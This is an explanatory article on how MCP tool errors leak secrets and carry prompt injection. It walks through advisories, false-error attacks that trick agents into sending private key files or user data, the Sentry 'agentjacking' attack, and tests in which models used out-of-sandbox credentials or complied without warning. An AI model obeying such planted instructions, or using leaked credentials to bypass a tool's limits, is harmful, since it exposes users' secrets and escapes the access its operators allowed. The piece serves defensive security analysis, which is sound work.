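Detailed errors carry another risk even if they contain no secrets. Patel and Pai have shown that a hostile tool can exploit an agent's tendency to correct itself.

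### One error written three ways

Suppose a Larkfield employee asks an agent how many copies of a novel are in the Leeds warehouse. The agent calls a tool named `find_stock` and enters "Leeds" as the site. The database uses short codes for its warehouses and rejects the value. The developer could return the raw error:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/srv/larkfield/stock/lookup.py", line 52, in find_stock
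    rows = db.fetch(query)
DatabaseError: invalid value for warehouse_site: "Leeds"
  query:  SELECT title, quantity, unit_cost FROM stock_levels ...
  server: stock-db02.internal.larkfield.example
```

A generic version would follow the web rule:

```
Something went wrong. Reference: LF-31177
```

A structured version would separate a code for software from a hint for the model:

```
{
  "code": "UNKNOWN_SITE",
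  "message": "The site is not a recognised warehouse code.",
  "hint": "Use LDS (Leeds), BRS (Bristol) or RTN (returns),
           then call find_stock again.",
  "safe_to_retry": true,
  "reference": "LF-31177"
}
```

| Version | What an honest agent gets | What an attacker gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | The cause, but not the correct code, so it has to guess | A table name, three column names, a file path, an internal host name and part of a query |
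| Generic | Only the fact that the call failed | Very little, if all failures look alike and take the same time |
| Structured | The correct code and the call to repeat | Three warehouse codes and confirmation that the tool checks them |

The raw error discloses the most information but omits the one fact the agent needs. The structured error includes that fact and leaves the technical details in the log. Its wording is also fixed and does not repeat the caller's text, so an outsider cannot use the input field to insert text into the error.

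The hint is safe only because Larkfield does not mind callers knowing its warehouse codes. The same design would be harmful in a login tool that responded to an unknown name by listing the valid ones. Before adding a hint, the developer has to decide whether everyone who can trigger the error may see what the hint reveals. The retry field needs similar care, because repeating a stock lookup is harmless, but a refund tool would first have to check whether the earlier refund had gone through.

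MCP does not define these fields, so other companies' software would not recognise them automatically. Mehan cites HTTP Problem Details as a precedent. This web standard separates a machine-readable error type from an explanation for people. The hint's wording probably affects the model more than the code does. Ray and Goyal's models did about as well with prose as with labelled fields. When Mehan gave two small models a code for the cause without any advice, they chose the right response slightly less often than before.

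The structured version also takes more work, because the developer has to anticipate each failure the tool can produce, write a hint for it and check what the hint reveals. Returning the exception's own text takes one line of code and covers every failure.

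## MCP servers that returned passwords and internal addresses in their errors

In August 2026, security advisories described two open-source MCP servers that passed exception text straight to the caller. mcp-searxng could return the password for a private search engine. The CKAN MCP Server could return host names, internal addresses and database errors that it had received from other machines.

### The search password in mcp-searxng

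SearXNG is an open-source search engine that gathers results from other search engines, and anyone can run a private copy. The MCP server mcp-searxng lets an agent search through such a copy. If the copy requires a login, the operator can include the user name and password in the web address stored in the `SEARXNG_URL` setting. The MCP server then logs in, so the agent never needs the password.

DevGuard's *GHSA-hjwh-xvfw-qrwj* (2026) traces what happened to the address in version 1.11.0:

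1. When the server started, it read the setting and printed the full address to its error output, which many systems collect as a log.
2. Once an AI application connected, the server sent it the same line as a log notification, a message in which an MCP server reports on its own activity.
3. When the application requested a search, the server checked the address. If the address was malformed or used an unsupported protocol, the check produced an error message that quoted it in full.
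4. The server sent this message to the application in another log notification, along with the stack trace.
5. It then raised the error again, and the application received the message as the reply to its search.

The first two steps happened every time the server started and connected normally. The error leaked the password only if the operator made a mistake in the address, so the notifications were probably the more common leak. Neither leak required an attacker to send anything unusual.

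The password reached the application but may not have reached the model. The server returned the failure as a protocol error, which MCP lets applications withhold from the model. Log notifications also go to the application. DevGuard lists the connected application and anyone with access to the logs as the parties who could obtain the password.

The developers had already written a function that strips the user name and password from an address, and the project's security documentation treated both as secrets. But the code that wrote the startup line, the notifications and the validation error did not call the function. The file that describes the server's settings to other software also marked the address as not secret, which is an understandable mistake because a web address is secret only when it contains a password.

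Version 1.12.0 fixed the flaw, which is rated Medium severity (5.5 out of 10). The advisory suggests replacing the quoted address with fixed text such as "SEARXNG_URL contains an invalid URL". An agent doesn't need the address, since it cannot correct the server's settings, and the operator can look it up. Upgrading does not delete copies of the address already in logs, so an operator whose address included a password should also change that password.

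### Upstream errors in the CKAN MCP Server

CKAN is open-source software for publishing public data, and the CKAN MCP Server lets agents query the sites that use it. MITRE's *CKAN MCP Server* (2026), published on 14 August, rates the flaw 3.7 (Low) and lists every version before 0.4.112 as affected.

Kodem's *CVE-2026-73844* explains two ways the server leaked information. In one, the server forwarded an ordinary request for data to a data site and decoded the reply. If the reply did not indicate success, the server raised an exception whose message contained the entire reply. Another function turned the exception into a tool result, which applications using MCP are supposed to show the model. In the advisory's test, the copied reply contained a simulated database error with an internal network address.

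The other leak came from the code that handled exceptions not caught elsewhere in the program. This code returned the generic message "Internal error", as the web rule recommends, but attached the original exception message in a separate field. A failed connection could therefore reveal the address the server had tried to reach and confirm that a machine there had refused it.

Kodem rates the flaw Low "on its own" because the server holds no credentials and sends none to the data sites, but warns in the same advisory that the flaw makes others worse. A caller who can get a server to contact an internal machine often cannot see the reply, but these errors could include it.

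A developer who forwards another system's errors cannot know in advance what they will contain. CKAN itself once had a similar flaw, according to *PYSEC-2026-1248* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities. When CKAN could not connect to Solr, the search software it uses, its error message could include Solr's internal address, potentially with a user name and password. CKAN's developers fixed this in version 2.10.

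The advisory recommends that the MCP server return a generic message identifying the failed action and write the details only to its log. This fix may withhold more useful information from the agent than the one for mcp-searxng. For example, a data site's reply might include the name of an unknown field in a query, which the agent could use to correct the query. The advisory also recommends limiting the length of any text the server passes on and removing secrets from it, which could preserve some of this information.

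### Leaks through server logs and ordinary results

Moving error details to a log protects them only if the log is secure. Two advisories from April 2026 concern n8n-mcp, which connects agents to the automation platform n8n. Here the caller sent the secrets to the server, the opposite direction from the earlier cases.

One of n8n-mcp's tools manages login credentials, so a caller may legitimately include a password or token in a tool call. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42282* (2026), the server passed each call's full inputs to its logging code before removing any secrets. Another part of the program suppressed some of this output, but the advisory calls that protection fragile. Version 2.47.13 stopped the leak at its source.

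GitLab's *CVE-2026-41495* (2026) describes the other flaw, in which the server refused callers who failed to log in but still logged the tokens and keys in their requests. A legitimate user whose request failed could therefore leave a working key in the log. Version 2.47.11 fixed this.

Hyperterse exposed information in successful responses. Developers use it to write database queries that an agent can run as tools without seeing the SQL. The agent searches for a tool by describing what it needs in plain language. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31841* (2026) reports that the search results also included the SQL statements behind the tools, which a filter that checked only errors would have missed.

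| Server | What leaked | Where it went | Score | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mcp-searxng | User name and password for a search engine | Server log, log notifications and protocol errors | 5.5 | 1.12.0 |
| CKAN MCP Server | Upstream replies, host names, internal addresses, database errors | Tool results and protocol errors | 3.7 | 0.4.112 |
| n8n-mcp, accepted calls | Credentials in tool inputs | Server log | 4.3 | 2.47.13 |
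| n8n-mcp, rejected requests | Tokens and keys | Server log | 5.3 | 2.47.11 |
| Hyperterse | SQL statements | Ordinary tool results | 6.5 | 2.2.0 |

Only the CKAN MCP Server and Hyperterse put the information in tool results, where a model would normally read it, and neither server's advisory describes a leaked password. In the other cases, the passwords and tokens went to applications and logs. They could reach a model if an application passed on the error or someone asked an agent to read the log.

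### Where a secret goes after an agent reads it

Suppose Larkfield's agent receives the failed report's error, which contains the database password, at step 3 of a task. The password then stays in the context at every later step unless the framework removes it.

The framework sends the context to the model at each step. If Larkfield uses a model that another company hosts, the password leaves Larkfield's network, and an agent that takes 20 more steps sends it 20 more times. The service's terms determine how long the provider keeps it. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

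The agent may also pass the password to another tool. If the employee asks it to report the fault to the IT department, it might reasonably copy the whole error into a support ticket. Everyone who can open the ticket can then read the password. If a different company runs the ticket system, that company also has a copy, and its server may log the inputs of each call, as n8n-mcp did.

The agent may also include the full error in its answer, and the employee may forward it to a colleague. People can forward an ordinary error page too, but an agent can copy the text into several places before anyone has looked at it.

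Applications often save the whole conversation. In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits found that the coding applications Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs in files that any user or program on the same computer could read. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, the firm's article, is mainly about long-term access keys that MCP software stores unencrypted on users' computers, and it discusses conversation logs because some users type credentials into the chat. A password in a tool result would be in the same logs. The firm also warned that a malicious MCP server could steal credentials from the conversation.

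In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Meta's Muse agent to archive the files it could see and send them to an online drive. The archive included agent logs, memory files and SSH key files, which people use to log in to other computers. The case shows that an agent's logs and memory can leave its environment through an ordinary request, although it did not involve an error message.

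OWASP covers these risks in its draft list of the ten main security risks for MCP. The first entry, MCP01, concerns secrets in model memory and protocol logs, and warns that attackers may recover them through prompt injection or debug traces. MCP10 concerns context shared between tasks, users or agents, which makes information from one available to another. If Larkfield's agent kept a shared memory of past faults, for example, an employee in another department might receive the database password weeks later.

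Another entry, MCP08, recommends detailed, unalterable logs of tool calls and changes to the context. Investigators need these records after an attack, but if a password gets into one, the company cannot delete it and has to rely on changing the password. Developers therefore need to remove secrets before logging, which n8n-mcp failed to do.

### What the severity scores measure

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for rating software flaws. For the five flaws in the table, version 3.1 of the formula reduces to

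$$\text{score} = 6.42\,[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)] + 8.22\,v\,k\,p\,u,$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The first term measures the damage. The values $c$, $i$ and $a$ stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56 for no loss, low loss or high loss. The second term measures how easy the attack is. It depends on where the attacker has to be ($v$), how complex the attack is ($k$), what privileges it requires ($p$) and whether a user has to take part ($u$).

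For mcp-searxng, the leaked password counts as a high loss of confidentiality, but the attacker needs local access to the machine and basic privileges:

$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.55 \times 0.77 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 \approx 3.60 + 1.83 = 5.43,$$

which rounds up to 5.5. An attacker can reach the CKAN MCP Server over a network without logging in, but the scorers rated the attack as complex and the loss as low. The two terms are about 1.41 and 2.22, which gives 3.7.

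The formula doesn't account for how many copies of a secret exist or how long they last. It also treats mcp-searxng's leak as local, because by default the server exchanges messages only with an application on the same machine. That does little to contain the leak if the application forwards the text to a hosted model or saves it in a synchronised folder. Scoring the flaw as exploitable over a network, with everything else the same, would raise its score to 6.5, which is still Medium.

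I think 3.7 is a fair score for the CKAN flaw by itself, since the server has no passwords to leak. The 5.5 for mcp-searxng is less informative, because a server that leaked the key to a company's payment system in the same way would get the same score. A password for a private search engine may be of little use to an attacker unless its owner has used it elsewhere.

Of the two n8n-mcp flaws, the one that affected rejected requests scores a full point higher, only because a caller can trigger it without logging in. But both flaws leak the caller's own secrets, and the person who gains is someone reading the log. Whether the caller had to log in has little bearing on how many people can read the log.

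The CKAN flaw's CVSS score also lists no effect on integrity. That makes sense if a person or an ordinary program receives the error. But an agent may act on the error text, which can come from a server that someone else controls, so this kind of leak can also carry planted instructions.

Kodem describes a CVSS score as a measure of a flaw's worst case, not of a particular company's exposure. For these leaks, the worst case depends heavily on the company. CVSS lets operators adjust a score for their own systems, and those whose agents share memory or keep long transcripts have good reason to do so.

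### What models do with credentials they come across

An agent that holds a password may use it. It might do so because an attacker has told it to, or because the password would help it finish the user's task. Anthropic tested related behaviour in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, which it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported on the results in November. The test counted scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

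| Model | Share of scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The result is relevant to many more companies than the few that can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

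These tests do not show how often a model would use a password from a stack trace, because they were not about error messages and their figures combine credentials with files. The rate could be higher, because the password arrives in the output of a tool the agent is allowed to use, with nothing to indicate that the password is off limits. It could also be lower, because most errors give the agent no reason to log in to anything. The large difference between Mythos 5 and the two newer models suggests that the behaviour varies greatly between models, so a company cannot assume that a leak is harmless because one model ignored the password.

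The rates may also be low partly because the models recognised that they were being tested. The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's automated audits of model behaviour, which are separate from the sandbox scenarios. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, an analysis of the model's internal state linked a concrete choice to an awareness of being tested. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. If it makes models more careful, they may use stray credentials more often in real work than in tests.

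Anthropic reported in September that when an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, took rare unwanted actions, it was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. An agent with that motive could still misuse a leaked password. Larkfield's reporting tool limits employees to certain reports, but the password in its error belongs to an account that may be able to read much more of the sales database. If the tool kept failing and the agent could also run commands, the agent might log in to the database directly to answer the question about late orders. The employee would get a correct answer and might not notice that the agent had bypassed the tool's limits.

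## False errors from a malicious tool

The errors that disclosed passwords and internal addresses were true, and nobody wrote them to harm the reader. But someone who controls a tool can return a false error whose suggested fix is the attack. Kosman demonstrated this for the security company CyberArk in *Poison everywhere* (2025). In 2026, Patel and Pai tested whether models are more likely to obey a hostile instruction when it arrives in an error.

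### CyberArk's calculator and weather tools

Kosman started from an attack described by Invariant Labs, another security company. An agent reads every tool's description before it calls any of them, so whoever writes a description can use it to give the model instructions. Kosman tried putting instructions in other parts of a tool's formal definition in the coding application Cursor. The model followed them in a made-up extra field and in the name of an input. Cursor's checks stopped two other attempts, although in one the model had already tried to obey.

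A reviewer who reads the whole definition can find such text before anyone uses the tool. Kosman then moved the instruction into the tool's output, which does not exist until the agent makes a call. One example is a calculator with a harmless description:

1. The model asks the calculator to add two numbers.
2. The calculator returns a false error, according to which the addition requires the contents of a private key file on the user's computer.
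3. The model takes this for a real requirement and reads the file with another tool, which a different server provides.
4. It calls the calculator again and includes the key in the inputs.
5. The calculator returns the correct sum.

The user asked for a sum and received one, so nothing looks wrong. The theft happens when the agent retries the call, which is also how it recovers from genuine errors such as a bad date or a wrong column name.

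The false error in this example is part of the calculator's code, where a reviewer might notice it. Kosman's other example, a weather tool, has clean code. It sends a date to an online weather service and passes on whatever the service returns, including the false error. Kosman points out that such a service could return normal responses while developers test the tool and malicious ones only when the requests look like real use.

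Kosman reports no success rates, so the demonstration establishes that the attack can work but not how often it does.

CyberArk's advice includes watching for tools that return requests for sensitive data, and for unexpected tool calls immediately after an error. The second check would also flag legitimate attempts to recover from an error. In Xu and Wu's tests, for example, an agent with an expired login could finish its task only by calling the login tool after the error.

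Kosman also wants models to recognise that a request for a private key in an error message is abnormal. That would stop both examples, since neither addition nor a weather forecast requires a key. It would help less against a request for something the tool might plausibly need. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks on ten models. The most successful attack used a tool that listed one unnecessary input, the name of the model calling it. The models supplied their names, which are hardly secret, in 76.5% of cases on average.

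### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, doubted that CyberArk had found much new. His *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) had discussed the security risks of tools built on MCP two months earlier. In *Poison everywhere* (Bogdanp, 2025), a Hacker News forum discussion of Kosman's article, Willison praised one of the examples but said that the article added little to "the known existing problem" that any installed tool could do terrible things, and he advised people to be careful what they install.

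The objection applies well to the calculator because MCP servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers, as Willison's earlier post explains. A hostile program running there can often read a key file without involving a model.

In September 2025, the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to its developer's own server. The developer did this by adding one line of code and did not have to deceive a model.

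The same case exposes a weakness in Willison's advice, because a user who inspected the package before the hostile version was released would have found nothing wrong with it. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), the first 15 versions worked as promised, and people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site unrelated to the forum, dates the hostile version to 17 September.

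The weather tool example is harder to dismiss. In the forum discussion, the user charleyc replied to Willison that the tool is legitimate and only the server behind it is compromised. Care at installation does not help, because the user cannot inspect the remote server, and its replies can change from one call to the next. The false error also gives the attacker a way to reach files on the user's computer, which the remote service cannot open without the user's agent.

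The CKAN MCP Server had the same weakness until its developers fixed it. Any data site it contacted could have chosen the text of its error messages.

In the same discussion, Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of tools: one that can access private data, one that exposes the agent to hostile instructions, and one that can send data to an attacker. In Kosman's examples, the file reader supplies the private data, and the calculator or weather tool both delivers the false error and receives the key when the agent retries.

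Removing any of the three stops the theft. A calculator does not need the internet, so its user can run it in a sandbox without network access, as another commenter's software does by default. A weather tool has to send its inputs to a remote service, so its user would instead have to remove the file reader or keep private files where the agent cannot reach them.

### The implicit-authority hypothesis

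Patel and Pai hypothesize that the same hostile instruction succeeds more often in an error than in a successful result, because errors have "implicit authority". They suggest that an agent processes an ordinary result as information, but when it receives an error, it looks for a way to recover and follows the suggested steps with less suspicion than usual. They draw on earlier research in which models gave more trust to text that appeared to come from the system itself.

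Their experiment, called VATS (Vulnerability Analysis of Tool Streams), uses a developer's assistant with five tools. One searches the user's code, and the others send email, read files, post data to web addresses and log in to services. The attacker controls only the search tool and cannot change the agent's instructions or the user's messages. The attacker tries to make the agent email a list of the user's files to an outside address. Patel and Pai used addresses that could not receive mail, so no data left the experiment.

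Patel and Pai instruct the agent to use its judgment when a tool fails, and mention retrying, trying something else or asking the user. They don't warn it about instructions inside error messages. They chose this neutral wording to measure how the models behave without extra protection, and acknowledge that a product with stronger instructions may do better.

They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder, and scored each response in three ways:

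- **Action compliance:** the model carried out the attacker's instruction, or proposed to.
- **Detection evasion:** the model did not flag the instruction as suspicious.
- **Task derailment:** the model abandoned what the user had asked for.

For comparison, each model also received three successful search results containing a hostile instruction. Patel and Pai then generated variants of a single false error, changing one property at a time, such as the supposed type of failure, the tone or the arrangement of the text. They based each new round on the three most successful variants from the previous one, and ended up with 39 or 40 variants per model.

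| Model | Compliance with successful results | With the first false error | Across all false errors | With the best false error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Average | 16.7% | 50% | 46% | 100% |

The scoring looks reliable. More than 80% of responses included a tool call, so the researchers could check whether the model had tried to email the attacker. Another language model judged the remaining responses. A second round of automatic scoring matched 94% of the original scores, and Patel and Pai checked the classifications by hand.

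However, VATS measures only whether an agent attempts to send an email, not whether harm results. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), a later study of hostile errors, separately recorded what an agent tried to change, what its software blocked and what damage followed.

The models that complied seldom warned the user. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged an instruction they followed. GPT-5.5 flagged 44% of the instructions it followed, so in those cases it recognised something suspicious and complied anyway. A warning in an agent's reply is therefore not evidence that the agent did not follow the instruction.

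Models also abandoned the user's task in 80% of the responses in which they complied. Some may only have postponed it. In a separate test, GLM-5.1's reasoning included a plan to send the email first and then retry the search. Qwen3-Coder dropped the task in 88% of all its responses to false errors, including many in which it did not email the attacker. A false error can therefore disrupt an agent's work even when the attacker steals nothing.

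### How little the tripling rests on

The paper's headline result is that false errors triple the success rate of ordinary prompt injection, from 16.7% to 50%. These percentages come from very few responses. For ordinary injection, four models received three successful tool results each, and two of the 12 attempts worked, both on Qwen3-Coder. For false errors, the same four models received one starting error each, and two of the four attempts worked. Every variant scored either 0% or 100% on a given model, as would happen if each model responded to each variant only once.

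Suppose that errors made no difference, and that the four successes fell at random among the 16 responses. The probability that at least two of them would fall on the four errors is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{2}+\binom{4}{3}\binom{12}{1}+\binom{4}{4}}{\binom{16}{4}}=\frac{396+48+1}{1820}\approx 0.24.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, and the evidence is probably even weaker than that suggests because the 16 responses came from only four models. The false error did better than the successful results on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, equally well on GPT-5.5, and worse on Qwen3-Coder.

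The comparison has another problem that more responses would not fix. Patel and Pai describe the instructions in the errors and the successful results as identical, but the examples in their appendix differ. In the starting error, the email is supposedly a step towards getting the search tool working again. The successful result contains a request for different data for a different purpose, and the agent already has its search results. A model might comply with the first and ignore the second because only the first includes a reason to act, regardless of how the model treats errors in general.

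The figure of 100% for the best variants is even less informative, because Patel and Pai picked those variants after seeing the results. They made no similar effort to improve the successful results. Suppose a false error had only a one in six chance of working, the same as the comparison messages. The probability that at least one of 40 independent variants would succeed is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{40}\approx 0.999.$$

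Every model reached 100% in the first round of changes. The paper lists nine changes from that round, and with nine attempts the probability is still 81%.

One change, which rearranged the message without making it more urgent or official, worked on all four models. Patel and Pai conclude that arrangement matters more than social pressure, but this result, too, could easily be due to chance. Of the nine changes, three worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, four on GPT-5.5, five on Qwen3-Coder and eight on GLM-5.1. If each model's successes fell at random among the nine, at least one change would work on all four models about 55% of the time.

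The results across all variants, from 23% for GPT-5.5 to 67% for GLM-5.1, are based on far more responses. They still overstate or understate the real risk, depending on the attacker, because the search favoured variants derived from messages that had already worked. With no other protection, all four models followed hostile instructions in errors fairly often. The results don't show whether they did so because the instructions were in errors, since nobody ran the same test on successful tool results.

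A fairer experiment would use the same instruction and the same excuse in both conditions, develop both equally and collect many responses to each.

### Whether models defer to errors

Zhang and colleagues had published a larger comparison in October 2025. Their benchmark contains 2,000 test cases, runs real tools through MCP and checks whether each attack took effect, for example by looking for a changed file. The attacks include false errors, tool results disguised as user messages, and hostile text in files retrieved by a legitimate tool. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* later audited ten of the benchmark's source files and confirmed how it constructs the false errors.

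| Model | False error | Result posing as the user | Text in a retrieved file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85% | 66% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66% | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 92% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Average of all ten models | 39% | 46% | 20% |

On average, false errors succeeded about twice as often as instructions in retrieved files, which appears to support Patel and Pai. But three of the ten models completed none of the user's tasks in the retrieved-file tests, and may never have opened the file with the instruction. The table shows the four models that completed more than half of those tasks. Three of them followed false errors more often than instructions in files, while GPT-5 almost always resisted false errors but followed 30% of the instructions in files. The two attacks also used different wording.

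Posing as the user worked better than a false error on six of the ten models. So even if models do treat errors as authoritative, a tool result can gain more authority in other ways. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Other experiments suggest that models notice errors, but that errors don't necessarily determine what they do next. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers 1,920 trials with six models. Agents recognised that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error, compared with 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format without an error.

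However, a model can notice an error and still fail to recover from it. Most of the six open models that Woo and colleagues tested seldom retried after a temporary error, but adding one sentence of explicit advice to the same tool result improved the next action of five of the six.

The newer models in Xu and Wu's tests also tended to follow the next step suggested in a genuine error message. Xu and Wu cite a study in which the most capable models most reliably followed instructions planted in tool descriptions rather than in error messages.

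These findings could have a simpler explanation than implicit authority. Models tend to follow instructions wherever they find them, and an instruction in an error looks normal because real errors often contain one. An attacker benefits either way, but the defence depends on which explanation is right. A model that treats errors specially might need training on errors, while a general tendency to follow instructions would need a broader remedy.

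Patel and Pai looked for more direct evidence in the reasoning that two of the models write before acting. They gave GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five hostile messages, three times each, both as a structured error and as plain text. GLM-5.1 described the attacker's instruction as a step in a procedure in 53% of its reasoning about the structured errors. It never did so with the plain text, where it sometimes called the instruction suspicious.

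This comparison is better controlled than the main experiment because it holds the surrounding conversation constant. But GLM-5.1 also called the plain text an "error message", so the test compares two formats for an error and provides little evidence about how errors compare with successful results. Patel and Pai also chose messages that had already worked on at least one model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, refused when it recognised a possible attack, and when it complied, its reasoning did not mention safety. Patel and Pai infer that a convincing error message leads the model to comply before it considers whether the instruction is hostile. The same pattern would appear if the model missed some attacks for reasons unrelated to the error message.

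Patel and Pai themselves write that a distinct "corrective reasoning mode" remains "speculative". They call for studies that look inside the models, for example by tracing which internal steps cause a model to comply.

### Why Gemini CLI and Codex refused

Patel and Pai also sent their false errors to two finished products, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Both are coding agents that a developer uses from a terminal. Neither followed the attacker's instructions in any test, and both flagged them as attempts to steal data. When the models were tested on their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro had followed 11 of 40 false errors and GPT-5.5 had followed 9 of 39.

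Patel and Pai offer two explanations. The agent framework may have protected the model, since both products read a file of instructions that the developer keeps with the code and flag risky commands that require the user's approval. The agents also may not have needed the broken tool, since each product has its own way to search code, which the agent could use to finish the task without repairing anything.

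Patel and Pai did not test the agents with the built-in search switched off, so the experiment does not show whether the guardrails were enough by themselves. They concede that the agents might have failed without the search. They also did not test GLM-5.1 or Qwen3-Coder, the models that complied most often, inside a comparable product.

The explanation matters to companies that build their own agents. Larkfield's reporting agent, for instance, may have only one tool that can look up orders. If that tool returned a false error, the agent would have no substitute, and the promised repair would appear to be its only way to answer the employee. Larkfield would also have to build its own approval step. Patel and Pai expect such custom agents to remain highly vulnerable unless their developers add protections.

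The refusals also do not mean Codex is safe from false errors in general. Darinor's *Agentjacking* (2026) lists Codex among the coding agents that ran an attacker's code after reading fake reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors.

Patel and Pai recommend that an agent ask the user before acting on an instruction in an error, and that technical error codes be kept separate from advice. Xu and Wu tested something close to the second idea by having a small model, GPT-6 Luna, delete every suggested next step from an error before the agent read it. In the tasks with an expired login and an unusable suggestion, this raised recovery from 45% to 82%. When they ran the same filter on 764 messages from real MCP servers, it removed the suggestion from 752.

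Those messages were not written to deceive, whereas an attacker could write an error that misleads both the filter and the agent. Filtering out good advice also does harm, because Xu and Wu's agents usually needed such advice to recover from a missing permission or a rate limit.

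## Fake error reports sent to Sentry

An attacker can put a false error in front of an agent without controlling a tool. Sentry, an error-collection service, accepts reports from anyone who has looked at the code of a customer's website. In June 2026, Tenet Security reported that coding agents had read false reports in Sentry and run the code recommended in them. Tenet named the attack agentjacking.

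### Why Sentry's reporting key is public

Suppose Larkfield Books uses Sentry on its website. When the basket page crashes in a customer's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report, and Larkfield's developers see it on a dashboard:

```
TypeError: cannot read "price" of an undefined item
  at basketTotal (basket.js, line 214)
  page:              /basket
  browser:           Firefox on Windows
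  before the crash:  opened basket, removed last item
```

A developer can tell from this that the total fails when the basket is empty. The crash happened on a computer that Larkfield does not own, so the shop might never have learned of it without the report.

The page sends the report to Larkfield's project using a Data Source Name (DSN), a web address that includes a public key and a project number. Sentry gives each project a DSN. The customer's browser needs it to send reports, so anyone who opens the page's source code can read it. Sentry's documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* calls this safe because a DSN only lets people submit events and gives no access to stored ones. It also says that anyone could send events containing "any information they want", but describes such abuse as rare. A company can block the sender's network address or replace the DSN, though the new DSN will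 be just as public.

An older thread on Sentry's forum, *DSN private/public*, explains that nobody can hide a DSN in browser code, so Sentry does not tell customers that it is a secret. According to one reply, the worst a stranger could do was send events to the account. Another user thought companies should still make some effort to keep DSNs private when they can.

Sentry's view was reasonable when people read the reports. A flood of false events could waste developers' time or bury a genuine crash. A false event that recommended a repair would look odd, because a customer's browser can detect a crash but can't determine how to fix the shop's code. There was still some risk, because people do sometimes run commands that strangers suggest, but a person had to decide to run them.

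### How the attack works

Sentry offers an MCP server, through which a coding agent can look up unresolved errors and read their details. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, describes an attack that goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from a company's website and sends Sentry a false error report, which Sentry stores with the genuine ones.
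2. The report contains what looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. It recommends running a diagnostic program.
3. A developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, and the agent retrieves the report through the MCP server.
4. The agent downloads the program from a public software library and runs it with the developer's permissions.

In the tests, the program belonged to Tenet. According to Darinor, it checked whether the developer's computer held credentials, such as those for Amazon's cloud service, and reported to a server that Tenet controlled. A criminal's program could have copied the credentials.

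The agent ran the commands through its own command-line access, since Sentry's MCP server does not run commands. Developers give coding agents this access for other work, such as running tests. Someone who reviewed the two tools separately might approve both, because the server only reads errors and the command line only runs what the agent tells it to run.

The developer's request also helped the attacker, because the agent's task was to resolve whatever Sentry listed, and one listed item included instructions for resolving it. An agent that began with the company's source code might have found no fault there. According to Darinor, the false report steered the agent away from examining the code and towards the recommended program.

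### What Tenet counted

In a summary of its research, Tenet reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on false errors "in controlled testing". Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, also reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

Tenet found DSNs belonging to 2,388 organisations and judged them open to false reports. Darinor notes that 71 of these organisations are among the million most popular websites. Sentry intends DSNs to be public, so finding one does not mean that the company made a mistake. The real total is probably much larger, because Sentry has four million developers as users, according to *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026). But the count does not show how many of the organisations had connected an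 agent to Sentry, or had let that agent run commands. An organisation that had done neither was not at risk from this attack.

The other two figures are harder to interpret because writers who covered the research disagree about what they measure. One account is *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), by the consultancy Propelex. Callahan wrote two others, the first about the original research and the second, *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (2026), about Tenet's talk at the hacking conference in August.

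| Account | What "more than 100" counts | What 85% measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muncaster | Real-world targets on which Tenet confirmed the attack | Success across the most popular agents |
| Darinor | Agents that Tenet tested | Attempts that ran the code |
| Callahan's first article | Agents that acted, over several "validation waves" | Success against Claude Code |
| Callahan's second article | Organisations in the tests | Success across those organisations |
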